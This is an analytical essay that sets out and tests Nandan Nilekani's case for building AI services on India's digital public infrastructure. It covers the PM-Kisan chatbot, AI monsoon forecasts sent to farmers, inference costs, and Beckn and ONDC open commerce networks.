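# Nandan Nilekani's argument for combining digital public infrastructure with AI

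## India's digital public infrastructure and Nilekani's case for adding AI

Nandan Nilekani is an Indian technology executive who co-founded and chairs the software company Infosys. He was also the founding chairman of the agency that issues Aadhaar, India's national identity number. He argues that India's shared digital systems for identity, payments, documents and commerce give it a base for AI services that reach the whole population, including people who cannot read. He is influential in Delhi. *Nandan Nilekani, the Plumber & the Platform* (Singh, 2026) describes him, at 71, as someone rival governments keep turning to. In July 2026 the current government put him in charge of a task force on examination reform, according to Business Today's *From Aadhaar to UPI* (2026).

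### The systems already in place

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) refers to shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. Larson, Pande and Chatterjee (2026), in *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, call these systems building blocks for public and private providers. A new lender or a small ministry does not have to invent its own way of checking who someone is or paying them. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the DPI Approach?*, say the term covers not only software but also an approach to digitising large systems.

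Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that India's identity authority links to a person's biometrics. To verify someone's identity, a bank or welfare office sends the authority the number with a fingerprint, a face scan or a one-time code, and the authority confirms or denies the match. India had issued more than 1.45 billion numbers by July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Empowering Governance through Digital Infrastructure* (2026). That total includes every number issued since 2010, so the number of living holders is smaller. The authority handled 2.31 billion checks in November 2025, according to Digital India's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November*.

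The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is an instant payment system that connects any participating bank or app to any other. A customer of one bank can instantly pay a vegetable seller who uses a different bank and app. In the financial year to March 2026, UPI carried 241.6 billion payments worth 314 trillion rupees. The Press Information Bureau counts 555 million individuals and 65 million merchants on the system and credits it with nearly half of the world's real-time payments by volume. Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat!* (2026) gives 24.72 billion payments for November 2026, up 21% on a year earlier.

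DigiLocker, which dates from 2015, is the government's service for storing and sharing officially issued documents, such as driving licences and education records. Diva Bhatia explains that users verify themselves with a one-time code through Aadhaar, so DigiLocker depends on the identity system. It had 724 million registered users in August 2026. IANS (2026) reported that a minister told parliament that documents had been accessed about 729 million times in the previous three years. That is roughly one access per registered user, so many accounts must be close to idle.

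The Account Aggregator system lets people consent to share their financial data between institutions. For example, when a shopkeeper applies for a loan, the lender can request a year of bank statements through a licensed intermediary (the aggregator). If the shopkeeper approves the request, the bank releases the statements to the lender. Joining is voluntary and no data is shared without explicit consent, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, which lists seventeen licensed companies. Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, reports in *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026) that customers had linked more than 310 million accounts and completed 500 million consents by September 2026, and that lenders had used the data for 8.4% of retail and small-business lending by value in the previous financial year.

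India's digital public infrastructure could not reach many people without cheap internet access. The Press Information Bureau reports 1.09 billion internet subscribers at the end of March 2026, and the price of a gigabyte of mobile data fell from 308 rupees in 2014 to 7.51 rupees in 2026.

### The 2023 essay

Nilekani made the case for adding AI to these systems in *Unlocking India's Potential with AI*, an essay the IMF (2023) published that December in its magazine *Finance & Development*. His co-author, Tanuj Bhojwani, headed People+AI, a programme that starts with people's problems and looks for ways to use AI to address them. They predict that before the end of the decade, more people will use AI every day in India than in any other country. They give three reasons: "India needs it, India is ready for it, and India will do it."

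Nilekani and Bhojwani calculate from census data that two Indians picked at random have a 36% chance of sharing a language, and roughly one Indian in four cannot read or write. Welfare meant for these people may fail to reach them. Someone who cannot read will struggle to learn that a benefit exists, work out whether they qualify, and fill in the form. They then depend on a helper who can read and knows the bureaucracy, but who may be misinformed or corrupt. Nilekani and Bhojwani conclude that "the hard part has always been in the distribution, not the solution." A person who can speak to a service in ordinary language needs the helper less.

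The essay argues that India is ready for AI because it has 790 million mobile broadband users, Aadhaar and UPI, and no old systems to replace first. It adds that digital services generate a great deal of data, and that the Account Aggregator leaves people in control of their financial data.

The last part of the slogan has the least support. The essay cites a government chatbot for the farmers' income support scheme PM-Kisan, nearly $250 billion a year in IT exports, and the second-largest number of software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, after the United States. These are decent evidence of willingness and skill, but when the essay was written it was too early to know whether a voice service actually gets illiterate people the benefits they are owed.

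### How the argument changed

In the same month, Nilekani proposed renaming digital public infrastructure "digital public intelligence" in a keynote at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit. The Sociable reported the speech in December 2023, one month after the United Nations and the Gates Foundation launched a DPI campaign. His examples included the translation of 20,963 court judgments into regional languages for the Supreme Court, and voice payments over UPI. He presented AI as a way to reduce complexity and open up knowledge, and he wanted it to augment people, not replace them. The new name did not catch on, and both Nilekani and the government's August 2026 release still use "infrastructure".

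At the same summit in April 2025, he was more cautious. Rediff's *India's DPI & AI* (2025) records his warnings that AI was not "pixie dust", that every transition is painful, and that public bodies and large firms would find adoption especially hard. He recommended narrow uses over grand ones. But he also linked the two technologies more directly than before, saying that "AI makes DPI better" and that DPI would be the basis for using AI. He expected people to move from keyboards and touchscreens to voice and video, which would open AI to a billion users, but he added that exorbitant prices would not work in India. He thought AI adoption might take ten to fifteen years in general and much less in India, because the foundation was already there.

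Nilekani made the largest addition to his argument in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. On a panel moderated by James Manyika of Google, he put AI agents at the centre of it. An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a user, such as finding a seller and placing an order. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* (2026), he says that "the real power of agents is in removing complexity for the user". His example was a farmer with spare solar power. Selling electricity to a stranger is new and complicated, and the farmer can do it only if an agent handles the complications. He wanted such agents to work over open networks, which are markets where buyers and sellers on different apps can deal with each other because the apps follow a common protocol. In 2023 he had mainly imagined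 people asking for information or help, whereas by 2026 he wanted them to trade.

At the same summit, he talked with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about why new technology spreads slowly. Amodei said that even if AI stopped improving, its economic effect could still grow well beyond its present size, because companies are slow to adopt the AI that already exists. Nilekani replied that India had practice in spreading new technology, which takes institutions, bargaining with incumbents and trust as much as the technology itself. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), which reports the exchange, gives UPI's volume as over 200 billion payments a month, but the official total is 241.6 billion a year, or about 20 billion a month.

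In August 2026 Nilekani presented the argument to economists at the India Policy Forum of the research council NCAER. He said that Western companies and governments concentrate on models, chips and data centres, but that these become commodities, and that India can become the "AI use-case capital of the world" by building applications. He also predicted that small firms will create most of the new jobs, since AI can more easily automate large organisations with rigid processes, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted wider credit, digital commerce networks and AI tools for small businesses. This adds very small entrepreneurs to the welfare claimants discussed in the 2023 essay.

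### The argument in steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many Indians cannot use services meant for them, because the services demand reading, form-filling and often a language they do not speak (2023).
2. Most Indians already have a digital identity, and hundreds of millions make digital payments and hold accounts whose data they can share (2023).
3. These systems supply AI services with data to learn from and with a channel through which to reach people (the data in 2023, the channel most clearly in February 2026).
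4. Speech in local languages, including the mixture of Hindi, English and Tamil that people actually speak, removes the need to read or type (2023 onwards).
5. An agent turns a spoken request into the necessary steps and hides them from the user (February 2026).
6. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a query, becomes cheap enough to offer to people with little money (April 2025 onwards).
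7. Models become commodities, so a country gains more from applying them than from building the best one (August 2026, with earlier versions from 2024).

From these Nilekani concludes that India can spread AI to a billion people, as it spread Aadhaar and UPI.

No one has yet met the condition in step 6. Nilekani told the February panel that a query costing 500 rupees would be useless to the people he has in mind. He largely left the problem to Manyika, saying he expected companies like Google to work on making inference cheap once the race for bigger models settled down. In March, at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in Delhi, he asked for AI priced in rupees instead of dollars (Business Today, 2026).

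Steps 2 and 3 have a different gap, because some uses of AI don't need DPI. A student who asks a chatbot for help with algebra needs a phone and a data plan, but none of the four systems described above. DPI matters when the answer depends on a record about the person asking, or when the conversation has to end in a payment or an official document. So the argument is much stronger for questions like "has my benefit been paid?" than for AI use in general.

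### An example from tuberculosis

Sunil Wadhwani, co-founder of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence and another member of the February panel, gave the clearest account of step 3. In his view, DPI both provides the data and data pipelines for building models and distributes the models once they are ready. His example was tuberculosis, and all the figures in it are his own.

The government keeps a patient-management database called Ni-kshay, which records every detected tuberculosis case in the country. It gave access to the institute, which built three tools for different points in a patient's treatment. One estimates the risk of tuberculosis from a cough recorded on a smartphone, so that health workers know whom to test first. Another automates work that used to pass through 64 government laboratories, and results now come back the same day. The third predicts which patients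 are likely to stop taking their medicine. Many stop because the medicine is so toxic, and drug-resistant disease is a common result. India has about 2,000 caseworkers for four to five million patients, Wadhwani said, and they use the predictions to decide where to spend their time.

The last tool is the best example of the data function. A model can learn to predict who will abandon treatment only from records of people who did, and a national database holds many of them. The cough test is better evidence for distribution, because government health workers were already in place to use it. Wadhwani said that without such channels, a model would cost far more to deploy and would not scale.

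He credited the cough test with a 25% rise in detection across the country in the year or so since its rollout began. That is a large effect for a programme still spreading, and he offered no comparison between districts with and without the test, so other screening efforts may account for some of the rise. Ni-kshay is also a single-purpose health database, and the example involves no UPI payments, conversations with an agent or sharing of bank statements. It supports step 3, for DPI in a broad sense, but not steps 4 and 5.

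According to Wadhwani, his institute's reading test, in which a child speaks into a phone for 20 seconds, costs five paise (a twentieth of a rupee) per child. A narrow model can evidently be that cheap, but an agent that holds a conversation and then completes a purchase needs more computation.

### Will India have the most daily users?

The 2023 forecast runs to the end of the decade and is so far unconfirmed. A fair test would require counts of daily AI users in each country, based on a common definition. The figures India publishes about its digital systems don't include such a count. The Press Information Bureau's release gives numbers for subscribers, payments, documents and public Wi-Fi hotspots, but not for AI users.

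The claim is also less bold than it sounds, because it concerns the number of people using AI, not their share of the population. If one in three of India's 1.09 billion internet subscribers used AI daily, that would be about 364 million people, more than live in the United States. China would then be the only serious rival. India could have the most users even if a smaller proportion of its people used AI than in many richer countries.

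Even if the forecast came true, it would show little about DPI, because hundreds of millions of Indians might use general chatbots on their phones with Aadhaar and UPI playing hardly any part. Evidence for Nilekani's argument would have to come from services that use the shared systems and reach people whom ordinary apps do not. Perhaps for this reason, the later slogan, "use-case capital", suits his case better. It describes a place with many useful applications, which is closer to what he wants but much harder to measure than a count of users.

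### Should India build its own models?

Other technologists in India dispute Step 7 more openly than any other step. In October 2024 Nilekani advised Indian startups to leave large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Silicon Valley, saying, "Our goal should not be to build one more LLM." In December he added that if India had $50 billion to spend, it should buy computing capacity and build an AI cloud, because foundation models, the large general models that others build products on, were not the best use of the money. Business Today (2024) reported the December remark, and Entrepreneur India's *How Perplexity Chief Aravind Srinivas Made Headlines This Week* includes both.

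Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, replied that India should both train models and build applications. He called Nilekani "awesome" but wrong on this point, according to NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Criticises "Awesome" Nandan Nilekani's "Wrong" Stance On AI*. Manish Gupta, head of Google Research India, also disagreed, even though his employer sells the sort of model that India would otherwise buy, according to TelecomLive's *Google counters Nilekani; says it's not LLM vs use cases*.

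Critics worry mainly about dependence. Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment* warns that India may again become a huge market for technology whose core others created, as it did with mobile phones and metro systems. The government has started to act through its IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 104 billion rupees, more than 38,000 AI chips and 12 teams chosen to build foundation models. Policy Circle considers this a useful start but not proof of capability. The article also draws a different lesson from UPI, Nilekani's best precedent. If UPI succeeded because everyone could build on a shared public system, the AI equivalent might be public AI infrastructure with applications built on top of it.

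Nilekani's reply has been consistent. According to Voice&Data, he argued in February 2026 that India should not compete only on frontier models, the most capable ones, but should lead in education, health and farming, where its experience of reaching a whole population is useful. In October he told the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that nobody can "bottle" this technology and that AI will have many suppliers, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). His priorities have scholarly support. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, cited by Fortune (2025), Jeffrey Ding finds that national leadership depends more on adopting a technology widely than on inventing it.

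In 2024 Nilekani said India should buy computing capacity, but in August 2026 he included chips and data centres among the things that lose their value. The two positions can be consistent, since a country may need plenty of something that earns its seller little, and cheap inference certainly needs computers. On that reading, though, "the value shifts to applications" is advice about where to look for profit, and it does not help a government decide what it can safely leave to others.

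The commodity claim should be testable. If it is right, the price of an answer of a given quality should keep falling, and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, should stay close behind the leading closed ones. Going by IANS's report, Nilekani gave figures for neither in August, so his premise remains a prediction. George, an opponent of Nilekani's argument, provides a little evidence for the premise in *The Wrong Scale*. He works as a product consultant and switches between Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code depending on the job, and models that one person can swap so easily do look like commodities. George accepts that this flexibility is rational for him but objects that a country's strategy is a different scale of problem.

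That objection seems right, because competition among suppliers can make models very cheap without guaranteeing that a foreign company or its government will keep supplying them to an Indian hospital or ministry. Krishnan Narayanan, who heads the research organisation itihaasa, proposes that India build its own foundation models for national security, health care and governance, and rely on global ones for less sensitive work. This would leave most of Nilekani's programme unchanged, though both include health care. Narayanan expects the training data to take a long time and a lot of money to assemble.

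## AI advice and forecasts for farmers

Farming is Nilekani's most frequent example, and several AI services for Indian farmers have now run long enough to produce figures. These figures measure reach, use or benefit. Reach is the number of people who have access to a service or are sent a message. Use is the number who ask a question or act on the message, and benefit is whether they end up better off. Officials mostly publish reach, which is the easiest to count.

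### The PM-Kisan chatbot

PM-Kisan pays income support to farmers who own land. Many of them had trouble finding out whether they qualified or why a payment had not arrived. In September 2023 the government launched Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for these questions, with the EkStep Foundation, the organisation behind Bhojwani's People+AI programme. A farmer opens it on the PM-Kisan website or app and speaks or types a question, or taps a common one, according to Wadhwani AI's *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support*. The chatbot uses Bhashini, the government's translation platform, and replies with the farmer's eligibility, application status or payment details.

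The service also depends on Aadhaar. TelecomTalk reports that farmers must authenticate with it to register for PM-Kisan, and that the money goes to a linked bank account. The chatbot is a fair test of Nilekani's argument because its answers depend on government records about the person asking.

The IMF essay reports that the chatbot had more than 500,000 users on launch day, but ordinary use is much lower. In February 2026 the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026), a written answer to parliament, put it at just over 8,000 queries a day and 9.5 million in total. A second answer in March, which TelecomTalk quotes, attributes the 9.5 million queries to 5.3 million farmers, or fewer than two each. For comparison, India had issued 116.4 million Farmer IDs by the end of November, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs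 ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026).

The official counts are inconsistent. Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra* cites government figures from April 2025 of 9.2 million queries in total and over 20,000 a day. Even 8,000 a day would have added about 2.4 million queries over ten months, but the total rose by only 300,000, or about 1,000 a day. Perhaps the daily averages come from busy periods, or the earlier total was too high. Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* claims more than 3 million resolved grievances for just over 290,000 farmers since an upgrade, so Wadhwani AI, the developer, and the government probably count users differently.

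Evidence of benefit is even harder to find. Members of parliament asked the ministry whether it had assessed how its digital programmes affected farmers' productivity and income. For the chatbot, the ministry reported the number of languages and queries, but no accuracy rate and no count of missing payments that later arrived. If the chatbot correctly tells a farmer that a payment has failed, that counts as an answered query whether or not anyone fixes the problem.

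### How well do the services understand farmers?

The chatbot began with five languages and now has 11, and the aim is to cover all 22 of India's scheduled languages. The number of languages also measures reach, but not how often the software mishears farmers who speak a strong dialect or mix two languages in a sentence.

Small error rates matter in a voice service because they compound over several steps, and a farmer could lose part of a crop to a wrong answer about pesticide. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes the steps for MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot for farmers in the state of Maharashtra. The software takes in the spoken question, translates it if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes, and returns a short answer that names its source. As an illustration, if recognition, translation and search each succeeded 95% of the time, independently,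 about 86% of questions would get through all three. At 90% per step, about 73% would.

Better training data should help. In Digital Watch's transcript of the February 2026 panel, Manyika says that Project Vani, Google's collaboration with the Indian Institute of Science, has released free speech data for more than 100 Indian languages, including 20 that no one had recorded digitally before. But new services still start with few languages. Bharat-VISTAAR, the national farm assistant that the government launched the same month, answers calls from basic handsets, which helps people without smartphones. At launch, callers could ask questions in Hindi or English, according to Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India*. Nine months later, Telangana was still working to offer it in Telugu, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

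### The 2025 monsoon forecasts

Farmers who rely on rain need to know when the monsoon will properly begin where they live. If they sow after a first burst of rain and a long dry spell follows, the crop may die. India's weather office has long issued a good early forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, but the date there does little to predict dates elsewhere.

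In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent farmers local forecasts up to four weeks ahead, using a system built by researchers at the University of Chicago and their collaborators. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models with rain-gauge records, testing most of them on years as far back as 1965. Up to 15 days ahead, most models predicted the monsoon's arrival more accurately than the historical average date did, typically by about two days in central India. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did no better than the average. No model was best on every measure. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, and AIFS, a European model that learns entirely from data. Google's GenCast also did well but took too long to run over many past seasons.

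A useful monsoon forecast has to improve on what farmers already know, including, by late June, that the monsoon is late. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 124 years of rainfall records to estimate what a well-informed farmer would expect on any given date. In one region, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, but the chance rises to 42% once the calculation includes the fact that it has not started yet. The team chose to send only forecasts that beat this updated estimate, which the AI models alone did not do beyond one week. The final system combined both models with the estimate of farmers' expectations and gave a probability for each of the next four weeks.

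The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of onset in a certain week, its error is 0.09 if the monsoon starts that week and 0.49 if it does not. For 2000 to 2024, the blend's one-week forecasts scored about 15% better than the well-informed farmer. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but was still positive at four weeks. This is a modest but real improvement on a problem forecasters have worked on for 150 years.

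The 2025 season was a hard test for the forecasts because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models predicted the dry period in runs that started on 20 May, and the blended forecasts scored about 20% better than the historical average that season.

The ministry sent the forecasts by text message in five languages to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The forecasts covered 28 squares, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven squares the rains had begun before the first message went out, and farmers in five others received a message one to three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues leave these late forecasts out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable when judging a model, but the 38 million presumably includes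 the farmers who received them.

### Did farmers change their plans?

Government call centres phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar after the messages. Between 31% and 52% said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. IANS's report of the survey mentions no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans in any year with unusual rain, so some would have done so without the messages. The percentages also don't necessarily apply to all 38 million farmers, because the survey covered only two of the 13 states and only people who answered the phone.

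Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are the right thing to measure because a single harvest depends on too much besides the forecast. A cautious farmer might buy drought-tolerant seed, harvest a little less in a year when the rain turns out fine, and still have made a good decision, just as people do not regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. If farmers understand a forecast correctly and act differently because of it, on average it has helped them. The argument is convincing, but establishing that the forecast changed their decisions requires knowing what they would have done without it, which cannot be determined from the phone survey.

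An earlier experiment in Telangana gives better evidence. Researchers gave farmers monsoon forecasts a month ahead, and the farmers tailored their investments to them, which brought substantial savings and avoided losses, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the Chicago group behind the 2025 system. The experiment shows that a good long-range forecast can benefit farmers, but it did not test the 2025 messages, which covered many more states. The 2025 programme's reach is well documented and it is plausible that farmers used its forecasts, but the evidence of benefit still comes from a different forecast.

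### The Uttar Pradesh network and AgriConnect

In both of these cases, a government department offers a service to farmers. The project closest to Nilekani's idea is an open agriculture network in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Google and the state government piloted it using Google's Gemini models. Manyika said farmers use AI agents in their own languages for everything from credit to crop prediction.

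The World Bank's AgriConnect is a worldwide initiative that aims to transform farming for 300 million smallholders, though Nilekani tends to use the name for the network itself. Sangbu Kim, the Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, told the panel that the Bank was extending the Indian model to three African countries, Brazil and the Philippines. He said it was still working out which parts to copy and what a lighter version would look like, and that this was not easy.

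Manyika said that digital tools in Uttar Pradesh had "real… measurable impact", but he gave no measurements, and neither he nor Kim said how many farmers had used the network. The World Bank's article quotes Urmila Devi, a farmer in the state, who can now photograph a problem in her crop and get advice at once instead of depending on someone else. Her account shows why people might want such a service, but not how many have it or whether the advice is right. According to the Innovation Commission, Iqbal Dhaliwal, head of the research network J-PAL, warned at another session of the summit that "without rigorous evaluation, we risk mistaking excitement for impact".

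Projects in other states appear to be further along. Farmers and officials downloaded MahaVISTAAR more than 3 million times within a few months, which the World Bank takes as proof of eagerness. Maharashtra next plans to have it help with tasks such as filling in benefit forms. Kerala's platform, KATHIR, holds data on more than 3 million farmers but was not yet fully rolled out in August 2026. High sign-up numbers may not mean heavy use, however. Kisan Sarathi, an older service that connects farmers with agricultural scientists, had 29.5 million registered farmers by June 2026 but had handled only 1.92 million queries in five years, or about one for every 15 farmers. Nearly all of them had signed up by visiting a local farm science centre, and just 21,517 through a mobile app, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026).

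### Can a better weather model be plugged in?

Nilekani's clearest argument for open networks was about weather. He told the February panel that if a network like AgriConnect had millions of farmers on it, "all we need to do is just plug in the latest weather model", and ten million of them would suddenly have the latest data. Manyika replied that something similar had already happened, citing the 2025 monsoon forecasts.

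However, the ministry sent those forecasts through M-Kisan, its own messaging system, rather than over an open network. It approved the forecasts and texted them to phone numbers it already held. Farmers did not choose between providers, and a rival forecaster could not have joined without the ministry's agreement. The ministry had already come close to Nilekani's ten million before the AI programme began. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes how the ministry sent earlier forecasts to 9.45 million farmers through the same system.

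This supports part of his argument, since a shared public system let a new kind of forecast reach tens of millions of people quickly, as step 3 predicts. But a central phone list was enough to do this, so his case for an open network remains untested. For a one-way message, a central list may even be better, because a single sender can refuse to pass on a forecast that is worse than what farmers already know. On an open network, somebody would have to take on the job of screening forecasts.

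"Just plug in" also leaves out most of the work. The Chicago team had to define a useful onset date, test the models on past seasons, correct their overconfidence and test the wording with farmers. A new Google model would need much of the same work. Swapping models is easier once a blend exists, because forecasters can add a new one without rebuilding the others. But Aitken and colleagues point out that the best model to add is the one that contributes the most information the others lack, which need not be the latest or most accurate.

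India moved somewhat closer to what Nilekani describes in 2026. In May the weather office launched its own AI model to forecast monsoon onset, covering 3,196 blocks (small administrative areas) in 15 states and one union territory. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the results were to reach farmers through software interfaces built by the agriculture ministry and through AgriStack, the shared system that holds Farmer IDs, village maps and records of sown crops. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* reports that farmers in Telangana could get the forecasts on WhatsApp as text, images or voice notes. Such interfaces make it easier to pass one forecast to several services, though the forecast still comes from the government.

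An open network's advantage should be in helping farmers act on a forecast. A farmer who learns that the rain will be three weeks late may want different seed, a loan or a buyer for another crop. An AI agent on a network with seed sellers and lenders could arrange these, which a text message can't do.

### What would a question cost?

A forecast takes little computing per farmer because the computer makes it once for a whole area. The 2025 system covered 28 squares for 38 million farmers, so on average more than a million farmers shared each forecast. Conversations with an AI take more computing per farmer because the model has to run again for every question.

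Suppose 100 million farmers each ask one question a day, or 36.5 billion questions a year. Answering them would cost 36.5 billion rupees at one rupee each, or about 1.8 billion at five paise each. The government's budget for Bharat-VISTAAR in the financial year 2026–27 is 1.5 billion rupees, according to Firstpost. If the government spent all of that on inference, it could afford about four paise a question.

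Actual prices fall on both sides of that line. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact* puts 2026 prices at $0.0001 to $0.001 for a simple request and $0.001 to $0.01 or more for one that needs specialised AI chips. At 90 rupees to the dollar, simple requests cost about one to nine paise and the others about nine to 90 paise or more. These prices are for AI requests in general, and a spoken question in Marathi or Odia also needs speech recognition and usually a spoken reply, which add to the cost. The closest Indian voice price is the five paise for Wadhwani's reading test, which is a much narrower task.

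A service for every farmer would already cost far less per query than the 500 rupees Nilekani called unworkable, but its total cost could still be many times the present budget. At today's level of use, price is hardly an obstacle. Kisan e-Mitra's 8,000 queries a day would cost about 2.9 million rupees a year at one rupee each, or 0.2% of what the government has set aside for Bharat-VISTAAR. Cheaper inference would not by itself bring more farmers to the chatbot.

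## AI agents that buy, sell and pay on open networks

A central phone list is enough for sending out forecasts, but for trade Nilekani relies on open networks, where an AI agent acts for the user. Several of these networks have been running long enough to have a track record, but agents that can make payments are much newer.

### How Beckn works

Beckn is an open protocol for finding, ordering, fulfilling and following up a purchase across different apps. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Email has one, which is why someone with a Gmail account can write to someone who uses Outlook. On an ordinary marketplace such as Amazon, by contrast, buyer and seller both have to join the same company's platform. Beckn Protocol's *One Protocol. Infinite Potential* divides a purchase into four stages:

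1. Discovery: the buyer's app sends out a request, such as an auto-rickshaw from the station to the market. A gateway passes it to sellers' apps, which reply with offers.
2. Order: the buyer picks an offer, the seller's app returns the final price and terms, and both sides confirm.
3. Fulfilment: the seller delivers, while the buyer's app can track the order, change it or cancel it.
4. Post-fulfilment: the apps handle ratings, refunds and complaints.

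Apps also need to verify that they are dealing with genuine members of the network. A registry lists every member app with its internet address and a public key. Each app signs its messages with a private key that only it holds, and the receiving app uses the public key in the registry to check the signature. If an impostor sends an offer in a real seller's name, the check fails. But the registry only establishes which app sent a message, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a shop's rice is good.

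In an interview, *Open Networks* (Schneider, 2025), Sujith Nair describes the origin of Beckn, which he created with Nilekani and Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect. Nair had been a consultant on Aadhaar before moving into urban transport. He recalls that Nilekani called him about transport in November 2018, and that within days they were planning a "mobility UPI". While writing the rules for rides, the team noticed that people find and order almost anything in the same steps, so they removed the parts specific to transport.

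Nair also says that an open network does not need a digital identity system, although the two can work together. So a country without a system like Aadhaar could still run an open network, and trading agents depend less on India's existing systems than Nilekani's argument suggests.

### A farmer sells spare solar power

Nilekani based his example of a farmer in Uttar Pradesh with spare solar power on a demonstration at the February summit, as Digital Watch's transcript shows. He did not go through the steps, but for a farmer who expects to have 10 kilowatt-hours to spare tomorrow afternoon, they would be roughly these:

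| Stage | What the agent does | What Beckn does | What happens outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Turns the farmer's spoken request into an offer with an amount, hours and a price | Brings buyers' requests to the farmer's app and returns the offer | The farmer agrees to sell and sets the lowest acceptable price |
| Order | Explains a buyer's response, or accepts it within the farmer's limits | Carries the agreed amount, price and payment terms | The farmer approves this sale, or has approved such sales in advance |
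| Fulfilment | Warns the farmer if the panels produce too little | Carries updates between the apps | The utility's wires carry the power and its meters record it |
| Post-fulfilment | Tells the farmer what was paid and raises any complaint | Carries the final bill and the complaint | The buyer authorises the payment and UPI moves the money |

Beckn carries the terms of payment but does not move money. On UPI, only the buyer needs to enter a PIN for a payment, so if an agent asks the farmer for a PIN to collect the money, that is a sign of fraud. People who are new to digital trade may not know this.

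Neither the agent nor the protocol can settle the hardest part of the sale, which is how to account for the electricity. Power from the farmer's roof mixes with everyone else's on the grid, so the buyer doesn't receive that particular power. The utility has to agree to credit the farmer's output to the buyer's account, and a regulator has to allow the sale and set a charge for using the wires. Someone also has to decide in advance who pays for the missing four units if clouds cut the farmer's supply from ten to six.

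At an illustrative price of five rupees a unit, the whole sale is worth only 50 rupees. If the agent calls a large model ten times at 90 paise a call, inference takes nine rupees, or 18% of the farmer's revenue. At nine paise a call, it takes less than 2%. The farmer could spend less on conversations with the agent by giving it a standing instruction to sell every day, but would then be trusting it with sales that nobody checks.

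Energy trading of this kind is still mostly limited to demonstrations and pilots. Beckn Protocol's slides list eight live networks of all types and more than 60 projects at various stages, with trading between individuals among the energy ideas its community is exploring. Electric-vehicle charging is further along. *Open Networks* (Shrivastava and Damle, 2023) describes a Beckn-based system that was already connecting India's scattered charging services. However, paying to charge a car is a much more familiar transaction than selling power from a farm to a stranger.

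Nair himself gave Schneider a far larger figure, saying that "about seventy-five gigawatts of energy transactions" take place on the protocol. But a gigawatt measures power, the rate at which energy flows, so the figure doesn't show how much energy anyone has sold. Demand on India's entire grid peaked at about 250 gigawatts in 2024, so he can hardly have meant the power that users were trading at any one moment. He may have meant the capacity of the equipment connected to the networks.

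### What people buy on ONDC

The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) is an Indian commerce network built on Beckn. During the pandemic, a government task force asked Nair for a platform to unblock supply chains. He replied that he had only a protocol, which they should think of as UPI for commerce. ONDC's first order, in April 2022, was for a bunch of coriander in Bengaluru.

ONDC's *Our journey* gives a running total of 100 million transactions in August 2024, 250 million in June 2025 and 500 million on 25 July 2026. The average was therefore about 15 million a month over the first interval and 19 million over the second. The network's annual review, *Building Bharat's Digital Commerce Infrastructure*, gives 218 million for the financial year to March 2026, or about 18 million a month. Calviño (2026), in *ONDC passes 500 million transactions as India's open commerce network scales*,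 cites government figures of close to nine million a month in June 2026, which can't be the same count. UPI carries more than a thousand payments for every ONDC transaction, even on the higher count.

Shopping has been the difficult part for ONDC. Retail orders nearly tripled from 2.1 million in December 2023 to 6 million in June 2024, while ONDC was paying apps for the orders they brought in. IndBiz's *ONDC sees 12% rise in transactions in June, driven by retail surge* (2024) reports that ONDC planned to cut these incentives by up to 75%. For an app with 10,000 food orders a month, the payment would fall from 70 to 21 rupees an order. ONDC later reduced the monthly maximum for each partner from 30 million rupees to 3 million, according to Business Today (2025). Retail orders peaked at 6.5 million in October 2024 and fell to 4.6 million by February 2025. PhonePe's shopping app, Pincode, left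 the network, and Paytm made ONDC less prominent in its own app.

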